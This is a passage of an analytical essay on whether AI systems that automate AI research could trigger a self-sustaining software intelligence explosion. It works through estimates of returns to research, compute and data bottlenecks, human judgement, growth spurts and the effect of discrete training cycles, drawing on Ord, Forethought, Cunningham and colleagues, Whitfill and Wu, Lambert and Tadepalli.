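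A better variety of wheat can't join the team that bred it, but a better AI system can. Ord explains how recent models use this difference. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, each as well as a skilled person, on a fixed stock of chips. If they halve the compute that each of them needs, the company can run twice as many. Research labour is then compute (C) multiplied by efficiency, or L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

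growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Compute is constant, so only A changes on the right side of the equation. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and progress accelerates by itself. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises.

The substitution assumes that two kinds of efficiency can be treated as one quantity. A measures the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of copies depends on the compute needed to run one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, puts the doubling time of both kinds of efficiency at roughly six months, with a lot of uncertainty, so the assumption is reasonable, at least for a first test.

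The same essay gives a version of the test that needs no exponents. In it, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, to six and then eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and then 4.5 months. If it rises by only half each time, they last 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months, and the model reaches infinite efficiency at the end of month eight. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the doublings slow down only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time the number of researchers doubles.

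Ord and Forethought use the letter r for different quantities. Ord's r is 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt once AI does the research. Forethought's r is λ/β, the return to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.3 and Forethought's is 1.6. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates.

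### Two paths close to the threshold

Small differences in the return to research around the threshold have large effects later. If β is set at 1 for simplicity, the return equals λ. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 13 per cent less time than the last if λ is 1.2, and 15 per cent more if λ is 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 100 days in both cases.

| Doublings completed | Gain in efficiency | Total days if λ = 1.2 | Total days if λ = 0.8 |
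|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 187 | 215 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 386 | 673 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 579 | 2,018 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000-fold | 724 | 10,088 |

On the faster path, the doubling times add up to about 7.7 times the first one, so efficiency would pass every finite level before day 773. On the slower path, progress slows but never stops, and efficiency still grows a thousandfold in five and a half years. The two paths would be hard to tell apart during the first few doublings.

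A λ of 1.2 is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work, since it means doubling the researchers more than doubles their output. But the doubling times depend only on the difference between λ and β. A λ of 0.8 with a β of 0.6 would produce the same faster path, with a return to research of 1.33 instead of 1.2. The ratio of the two exponents therefore determines whether progress accelerates, but doesn't by itself determine how quickly.

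Whether efficiency becomes infinite at a fixed date also depends on the form of the equation. Ord points out that if dA/dt were proportional to A log A, efficiency would eventually outgrow every exponential curve but remain finite at every date. Nobody has strong evidence for exactly which equation describes AI research.

λ and β can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI becomes very good at improving one part of model-building but not the rest. If training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, making one of them a thousand times more efficient would only cut the total by about half. Measurements taken during the spurt might suggest that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, but it would weaken once the unimproved step used most of the compute. Crossing the threshold once is therefore enough for a short burst but not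 for a runaway.

### Estimating the return from past progress

The test needs only the ratio of λ to β, and past progress offers a way to estimate it. If efficiency has been growing at a steady percentage rate, then L^λ must have been rising just as fast as A^β, because otherwise the growth rate would have changed. It follows that:

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

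If efficiency doubled twice in the time that research effort doubled once, for example, the return was 2.

Research effort includes compute for experiments as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs by weighting the growth of each by its share of research spending, on the assumption that companies spend most on what helps most. They cite estimates that the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that researchers' salaries account for around a third of the cost of training models. Taking 2.5-fold growth for staff with a weight of one third, and 3.3-fold growth for compute with a weight of two thirds, research effort grows about threefold a year. (The average has to be taken on a logarithmic scale, like the growth rates in the formula.)

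Cunningham and colleagues also list five estimates of how fast efficiency grows. Most cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pretraining efficiency tripled each year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues put the growth at 1.5-fold for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest ones. For the whole process of building a model, Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold in 2025, and Ho estimated tenfold in 2026. Dividing each estimate by the same growth in research effort gives very different returns.

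| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small runs | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest runs | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues assume in their own calculation that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. They say that effort is probably growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months. Unless efficiency growth has sped up to match, dividing it by the larger growth in effort would lower every return in the table.

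### Why estimates of efficiency growth differ so much

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate how much AI would have improved from extra compute alone and credit the rest to better algorithms. Suppose that models improved in one year as much as they once would have with thirty times the compute, and researchers estimate that developers used five times as much. Efficiency would then appear to have risen sixfold. But if developers really used ten times as much, efficiency rose only threefold, and the estimated return falls from 1.6 to 1.0. AI companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, so errors of this size are quite possible. They may help explain why two estimates for the whole process are as far apart as 3.5-fold and tenfold.

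Estimates also depend on which task is measured. In figures collected by Forethought, training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, about every 8 months for language models, every 4 months for Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota. The Go and Dota figures come from rougher analyses of short periods. Among computer algorithms of all kinds, close to half of the families examined had hardly improved on large datasets in several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency at least once a year on average. Forethought relies mainly on the results for language models, because AI that automates research will probably resemble them. The estimate for language models is still uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

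Estimates that measure only pretraining also miss gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and the software that lets a model use tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single technique of this kind often improved a model in a particular domain as much as five times the training compute would have. The price of running a language model of fixed quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but that overstates the gain from software because chips also became cheaper and sellers accepted lower profit margins.

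Gundlach's finding is the biggest problem for a software-only acceleration. If new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, then some of the apparent progress in software came from having more compute to use it on. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until somebody builds more chips.

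Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning ever larger training runs and didn't need to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong incentive to find algorithms that make better use of small runs. Cunningham and colleagues think this could keep rapid self-improvement feasible, but past data can't show whether they are right, because leading developers have never had to work under that constraint.

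### Forethought's estimate of the return

Forethought estimates the return using data from several fields where researchers have tracked both progress and effort. The first five figures in the table are central estimates by Epoch AI. Forethought calculated the last one by comparing the median improvement in algorithms, 28 per cent a year, with growth of about 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States.

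| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimising under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The figure for image recognition is the most relevant to AI, and its 90 per cent range is 0.8 to 2.4. These figures leave out gains from fine-tuning and from running models faster, which multiply the gains from better training and might double the return. The figures also leave out new capabilities, which might double it again. Allowing for both, Forethought's best guess is that the return is currently between 1 and 4.

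Research on computer hardware has had even higher returns. An earlier report by Davidson estimated the return at about 7 historically and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though Forethought says these estimates may be somewhat too high. Thorstad's example of the chip industry also implies a return of about 5, because a little over four doublings of yearly research effort produced roughly 21 doublings of transistor counts.

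However, most of Forethought's figures count only people as research effort. The compute available for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, so the gains attributed to researchers include those that the extra compute made possible. Researchers may also have found easy improvements each time larger computers let them work at a new scale. They would lose both advantages if the stock of chips stopped growing, so Forethought cuts its estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for that case.

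Both the increase and the cut are informed guesses, and the resulting range, from half the threshold to twice the threshold, favours neither answer. Forethought concludes that a self-sustaining software acceleration is "at least decently likely" if AI automates all of the research and the hardware stays fixed, and that nobody can be confident either way. The range supports the claim of uncertainty better than the claim that acceleration is decently likely. The essay *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes experts as sharply divided over whether harder-to-find algorithms or a shortage of compute would stop the loop. Historical data can't easily separate these possibilities because people and compute grew together.

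Even with a return below 1, progress could be very fast for a year. When AI first becomes able to do all the research, a company could run an enormous number of copies, and Forethought guesses that the doubling time might fall from six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes one month and the return is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about thirtyfold in ten months and growth continues to slow after that. With a return of 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and efficiency in the equation would become infinite in under three months unless the return fell first, as Forethought expects it eventually would.

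### How much an extra point of capability adds to research

The model so far assumes that AI does all the research and that doubling its efficiency doubles research effort. Neither is true yet. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with quantities that somebody could measure today. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

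Each effect is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities together gives the percentage gain that results when an initial gain of 1 per cent passes once around the loop.

They take the return to research to be 1. To estimate how efficiency affects capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 15 points when training compute grows tenfold. They assume a tenfold improvement in efficiency has the same effect, because a developer could use either to train a better model. At that rate, each point gained through better algorithms takes about 15 per cent more efficiency.

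With a return of 1, a further 15 per cent of efficiency at the same pace requires about 15 per cent more research effort than before. To sustain that pace, each extra point on the index must therefore make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, which is their threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

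The present effect is hard to measure, and Cunningham and colleagues make only a rough estimate. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with its first coding agent. Studies at the time disagreed about whether AI helped engineers, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. If the effect rose from no gain to a fourfold gain over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent.

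On these numbers, the loop has a little under 60 per cent of the strength required to keep accelerating. AI is speeding up its own development, but each gain is too small to lead to the next without more people and chips. Better AI also earns money to buy more chips, but the calculation leaves out this loop because it is slower.

Almost every number in the calculation could be wrong by enough to matter. The return to research matters most, because the threshold is inversely proportional to it. If the return were 2.1, as the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth implies, a point on the index would have to add only about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough to keep accelerating. If the return were 0.8, the threshold would be about 18 per cent. But the 2.1 figure may not be consistent with the rest of the calculation, because the tenfold estimate includes gains made after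 pretraining, which may not raise the index in the same way as extra training compute does.

The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, and the effect has probably been growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by half and the last eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain, each recent point would have added about 13 per cent, close to the threshold. In a study quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate by October 2026. But the company's spending on compute was also growing quickly, so faster progress doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself.

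### Why Naam finds a larger gap

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away, compared with about 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Naam links to their paper as the model behind his chart of the loop's strength, so they probably use the same equation with different numbers.

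Cunningham and colleagues' 9 per cent is best treated as an upper figure, because they call the fourfold gain behind it very likely an overestimate and because that gain describes how much faster engineers do their own tasks. AI research also needs compute for experiments, and the supply of compute doesn't quadruple when engineers work four times faster. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total research effort by only about 60 per cent. Spread over 16 points, that is just under 3 per cent a point, so the loop would need to be about five times stronger to keep accelerating. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. With a twofold gain, the same calculation shows that the loop would need to be more than ten times stronger.

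A separate method gives a similar answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that each extra point on the capability index raises research effort by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by how much the point improves those researchers. They cite evidence that one point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the model. If a company spent a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, one more point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to its research effort, which would make the loop 5 to 10 times too weak to keep accelerating.

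Either calculation would account for Naam's range, although he may have reached it another way. Both seem closer to the present state of AI research than the 9 per cent figure, because they allow for work that more productive engineers can't speed up. The gap could still close. By the second method, the loop would reach the threshold if running AI researchers took between half and nearly all of the research budget, or between a quarter and a half if the return to research were 2.1. Companies don't publish this share, but judging by OpenAI's hundredfold increase, it could change a lot in a year.

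Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find can't by itself settle whether AI progress will keep accelerating. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model to that progress. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes their conclusion that ideas are probably getting harder to find, and that each unit of progress has taken more research input than the one before. That supports a β above zero, which Forethought and Ord also assume, but β would have to be greater than λ to rule out self-sustaining acceleration.

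A low λ could do that even if ideas became harder to find only slowly. The estimates of λ/β come from human researchers, and λ may be lower for near-identical copies of one model. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel helps to solve many problems faster but does little to help them solve harder ones, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. He would like more experimental data. Cunningham and colleagues describe one such test by METR, in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. It found the first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars, while human contributors could keep finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1 per cent of extra speed. The agent's results came from a single run, and a better model might get much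 further before it stalled.

If λ and β were both 0.8 for human researchers, their return would be 1. Replacing them with near-identical AI copies whose λ was 0.4 would cut the return to 0.5, no matter how many copies the chips could run. Any acceleration would then have to come from AI systems that think better than their predecessors. A model that counts only the number of researchers can't represent that improvement.

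## Checking whether compute, experiments, data or people hold research back

If AI labour becomes vastly more plentiful while chips, training data or human judgement remain scarce, one of those inputs may limit how fast research advances.

Suppose AI speeds up the tasks that take 900 days of a 1,000-day research project a hundredfold, but doesn't speed up the rest. Those tasks now take 9 days and the rest still take 100, so the whole project runs about 9 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could make it at most 10 times faster, the same limit as in Thorstad's programming example, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law.

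The calculation assumes the slow part stays the same size. But a team with abundant AI labour might reorganise its work, for instance by thinking much harder about each experiment and running fewer. How much this helps depends on how well labour can replace compute.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will use about σ per cent more compute per employee. The standard formula is:

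research effort = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is research compute and L is labour, human or artificial, with both set to 1 at today's levels. γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and adding labour can raise research effort without limit even if the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers are added. The table weights the two inputs equally. Its ceilings follow Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and the middle column applies the same formula to a thousandfold increase in labour.

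| σ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 266 | no ceiling |

Estimates of σ from other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, and one for American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research resembles manufacturing, even unlimited AI labour would speed it up only about sixfold. The ceiling on the speedup also depends heavily on the weight given to compute. If that weight is two thirds, roughly compute's share of research spending, the ceiling for a σ of 0.83 drops from 32 to under 8.

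Research can hit such a ceiling and still produce a short burst of faster progress. Suppose efficiency has been tripling each year, λ and β are both 1, and research effort jumps 32-fold and stays there. Efficiency would then rise 32-fold in under eleven months. By then, ideas would be so much harder to find that growth would be back to its old rate.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when acceleration can continue, depending on σ. If σ is above 1, the return to research has to exceed 1, as in the previous section. If σ is exactly 1, the return multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. In a forum comment, Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That gives labour a weight of about 41 per cent, so the return would have to be at least 2.4, while the highest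 of the earlier estimates for language models was 2.1. If σ is below 1, acceleration continues only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then produce an explosion without AI.

These conditions assume that better algorithms increase the number of AI workers but not the number of experiments. Forethought objects that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If efficiency raises both inputs equally, research effort grows in proportion, and the test is again whether the return exceeds 1, whatever the value of σ. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R and D process* similarly criticizes the formula for describing how inputs combine at one moment but leaving out how accumulated ideas make the same inputs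 more productive later.

A low σ hinders the acceleration much less if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, but it could stop the acceleration if experiments have to grow along with the models.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests the two are substitutes. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

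Their first calculation uses the total amount of research compute and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, a thousandfold increase in labour would speed up research about 330-fold. The second calculation counts near-frontier experiments, those close in size to a company's largest training runs. These runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as computation became cheaper. This calculation gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value has no meaning in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

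The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. But the assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, even though the second calculation is meant to estimate how companies trade these experiments against labour. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot.

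The first estimate isn't secure either. The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar in every check, but calculating compute prices differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the threshold of 1, though with a standard error of about 0.1, the true value could easily be 1.

Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which calculation is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats the findings as ranging from perfect complements to substitutes. σ may not have a single correct value. Whitfill suggests that it could fall as AI labour grows, in which case an explosion might begin and then fizzle once σ dropped below 1.

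### Settling the matter by experiment

Epoch AI has proposed that a laboratory give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers. The laboratory could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measure the gains from better data separately from the gains from better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

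Epoch acknowledges that only a few companies can afford to test an idea at the largest scale, and that researchers might still use a bad model to interpret good results. One critic doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. The critic would rather study what stops AI from doing the real tasks involved, such as its need for large amounts of data and its trouble learning on the job.

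Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions of the trial. One would replace human labour with AI labour. Another would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

However, doubling an input is too small a change to tell us much. With equal weights, twice the labour raises research effort by 38 per cent if σ is 0.71 and by 41 per cent if it is 1, and no survey of managers could detect that difference. With a hundred times the labour, effort would rise about 4-fold and 10-fold respectively. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for an experiment, but it could run a hundred times as many agents on a problem, so the version of the test that uses AI labour looks the most promising.

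### Experiments

The need for experiments may limit research because researchers usually can't tell whether an idea will work until they try it. Once they have found the easy improvements, they need more experiments for each new one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs.

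Experiments use so much compute that there should be plenty to save. Forethought expects AI researchers to run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and remove waste from the software. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. It provides a large gain once, and the gains would continue only if AI kept getting better at learning from small tests.

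Forethought also points to the past decade, when training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Researchers worldwide can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence that algorithmic progress doesn't strictly require experiments at the largest scale. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips, because the total compute available for smaller experiments grew enormously over the same period.

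Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in manufacturing. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a plentiful input, and fast AI workers might reorganise in weeks. The economic estimates also cover increases in the number of workers but not in their ability. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

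The formula may be unreliable for an intelligence explosion, which would change the ratio of labour to capital by many orders of magnitude. Economists often fit it to data in which that ratio varies by about a factor of two. Some critics imagine today's AI researchers with only one person and an abacus to do their calculations. With a σ of 0.67, the formula implies that replacing the abacus with modern chips would speed up their research at most fourfold, an absurdly small gain.

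Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, mainly because its author finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. This judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers, and the formula only converts it into a value of σ. Forethought concludes that compute probably won't block the early stages of an explosion but may well block the later ones. It tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year on existing hardware. The conclusion about the early stages may be less secure than this suggests, because the table already shows a threefold difference between σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 at a thousand times the labour.

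### Training compute

A laboratory with excellent ideas still needs compute to train the next model. If the newest algorithms help mainly in large training runs, as Gundlach's finding suggests, better ideas can't fully replace more chips. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so nobody has seen how AI develops without that growth.

A company could respond by moving chips from experiments to training. Based on 2024 figures for OpenAI, this could make the final run up to ten times larger, but the company could do it only once and would have no chips left for experiments. It could also look for improvements that don't need a bigger run, such as better tools around the model or better training data. Forethought argues that these alternatives make compute less of an obstacle than it appears, because progress can continue as long as one route to better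 AI still works. That is a fair point, but the remaining route might be much slower than the ones that fail.

If the acceleration is not limited to software, AI companies can use their revenue to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop already operates, although investors still provide most of the money, and that it might fail if investment outgrows the economy that has to pay for it. Local opposition is another constraint, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

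### Data

Improvements that researchers credit to algorithms may come from data instead. In *State of play of AI progress*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that much of AI research consists of poking around in data and building intuitions about it. While working on the model Tülu 3, he and his colleagues found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find rather than something an AI could have reached by steadily raising a score.

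Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of these gains can't be repeated. For example, once developers have filtered the junk out of a collection of web pages, filtering it again achieves little.

AI could get around a shortage of training data by producing its own. Chen and colleagues find in their survey of self-improvement research that this works for tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics, but deteriorates on other tasks. A program can discard wrong proofs and broken code before the next model learns from them. Without such a filter, the model also learns from its predecessor's mistakes, and repeated rounds can lead to model collapse, in which outputs become less varied and less accurate. They also describe an influential finding that language models mostly can't correct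 their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse by trying.

Developers can also get more from the data they have. Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 estimate of efficiency growth appeared in the previous section, argue that most algorithmic progress helps them do this, which would make a data shortage less serious. AI could also design practice environments in which later models learn by trial and error. Cunningham and colleagues think the supply of these environments could grow more easily than the supply of good text, though people are only beginning to learn how to build them well.

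A shortage of data therefore seems unlikely to stop a short burst of improvement in coding and mathematics, where results are easy to check. It is a more serious obstacle to a full runaway, which needs AI to improve in fields where reliable feedback is scarce or slow.

### Human judgement

AI may be unable to do some parts of AI research for a while, no matter how many copies a company runs. Tadepalli points out that the usual models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do.

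Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. If doing more of one task can't make up at all for doing less of another, unlimited AI labour raises research output to ten times what the people could produce alone, as in Amdahl's law. With an elasticity between tasks of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling is about 370 times. For acceleration to last, AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. It must also do its existing tasks with less and less compute, because otherwise the same chips would have to cover more work as it took on new ones.

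Tadepalli estimates the speed of this takeover from METR's time horizon, assuming that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. On that assumption, each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the work humans still did. The resulting return is 3.45 for the takeover of human tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both have to exceed 1 for an explosion, but both ranges of uncertainty extend below 1. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The return for the takeover of human tasks failed to exceed 1 in about 15 per cent of simulations. The model leaves out compute for experiments and training.

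The estimate for human tasks is probably too optimistic. Choosing which of ten research directions to fund might take an afternoon but depend on twenty years' experience, so its length is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. METR's tasks also have results that testers can score, while Chen and colleagues identify choosing research directions as the part of the loop that still needs people. They divide the difficulty into checking whether a direction was good and deciding what deserves checking, and better automatic tests would help only with the first.

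AI is making progress on this too. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. In other studies they cite, reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly, but AI had weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

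### Lambert's practical brakes

Lambert accepts that AI already helps build its successors. In *Lossy self-improvement*, another Interconnects essay, he argues that friction will cancel much of the gain, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect.

Lambert thinks AI can automate only narrow research. An agent can keep lowering a model's prediction error, but the model with the lowest error isn't necessarily the most useful. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in fine-tuning is gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other skills. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML during his doctorate. It was meant to design models automatically, but it never changed how he worked.

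Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. Researchers benefit greatly from running three or four at once, and some can use thirty or forty, but few could think of three hundred useful tasks every day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem, especially because near-identical agents tend to propose similar solutions.

Company politics is the last obstacle Lambert lists, and he considers it a small one. People compete for chips, and executives are unlikely to let AI use billions of dollars' worth without supervision. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute for coding models suggests that companies may hand over compute more readily than Lambert expected, though it doesn't mean AI decides which large experiments to run.

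A reader who considers a rapid explosion likely replied at length to Lambert's earlier essay criticising *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. *AI 2027* already assumes that superhuman programmers would speed up AI research only about fivefold, and the reader guessed threefold. In the scenario, the speed-up reaches about 25-fold only after AI can do everything human researchers do, including the messy work with data. *AI 2027* estimates that getting from one stage to the other would take roughly five years of research by humans alone, and considerably less with AI assistance.

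The brakes Lambert describes therefore apply mainly while people still direct the work. They give good reason to expect this period to last longer than enthusiasts predict. They would do less to slow AI that has better research judgement than the people directing it, but Lambert doubts that current methods will produce such AI soon.

### Growth spurts

AI is likely to speed up the parts of research that are easy to check long before the rest. A test can show within minutes whether a change makes a model run faster, whereas a new architecture, the basic design of the network, may need an expensive training run. This imbalance would cause the growth spurts described in the previous section. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

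1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose both processes start at 2, so that overall efficiency is 1, and AI can improve only the second.

| Improvement in the second process | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1 per cent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.5 per cent |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 0.09 per cent |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 0.01 per cent |
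| unlimited | 2 | none |

The spurt ends because almost none of the later improvement reaches the next model, as the last column shows. A low limit on how much one process can improve also ends a spurt. For example, if programs already use half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double their speed.

Progress would resume if AI learned to improve the first process too. After a 100-fold gain in the second process, a tenfold gain in the first would raise overall efficiency from about 2 to about 18 times its original level. AI progress could therefore come in jumps, with long pauses while AI or people work out how to speed up whichever part has become the slowest.

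## Checking how fast the cycle can turn and where it stops

The growth equations in the last two sections treat improvement as continuous, so every AI researcher becomes more productive as soon as an AI system finds a better algorithm. In practice, somebody has to build the discovery into a new model first, and a training run takes months. Ord worked out that this delay makes singular growth, which would pass every finite level before a fixed date, much harder to achieve. The delay does far less to prevent growth that is merely faster than exponential.

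### What continuous equations overstate

Suppose that an AI system's capability, A, starts at 1 and that each cycle of research adds A² to it. In the continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², with time measured in cycles, and A becomes infinite at the end of the first cycle. But if the gain arrives only when a cycle ends, A is 2 after the first cycle, then 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after six cycles, more than 10 trillion. This growth is very fast, but A never becomes infinite, because each cycle adds a finite amount and only a finite number of cycles fit before any date.

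The difference comes from compounding. A savings account grows slightly faster if the bank adds interest every day instead of once a year. The effect is far bigger when the growth rate rises with the balance. If the researchers could put their progress to use four times during the first cycle instead of once, A would end the cycle at about 3.7 instead of 2. The continuous equation assumes that they put their progress to use at every instant.

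Continuous equations work well when the steps are very short. When a microphone picks up the sound of its own speaker, the volume rises in steps, but Ord notes that each step lasts only about a tenth of a second when the two are 30 metres apart. A step as long as a three-month training run is too long to ignore.

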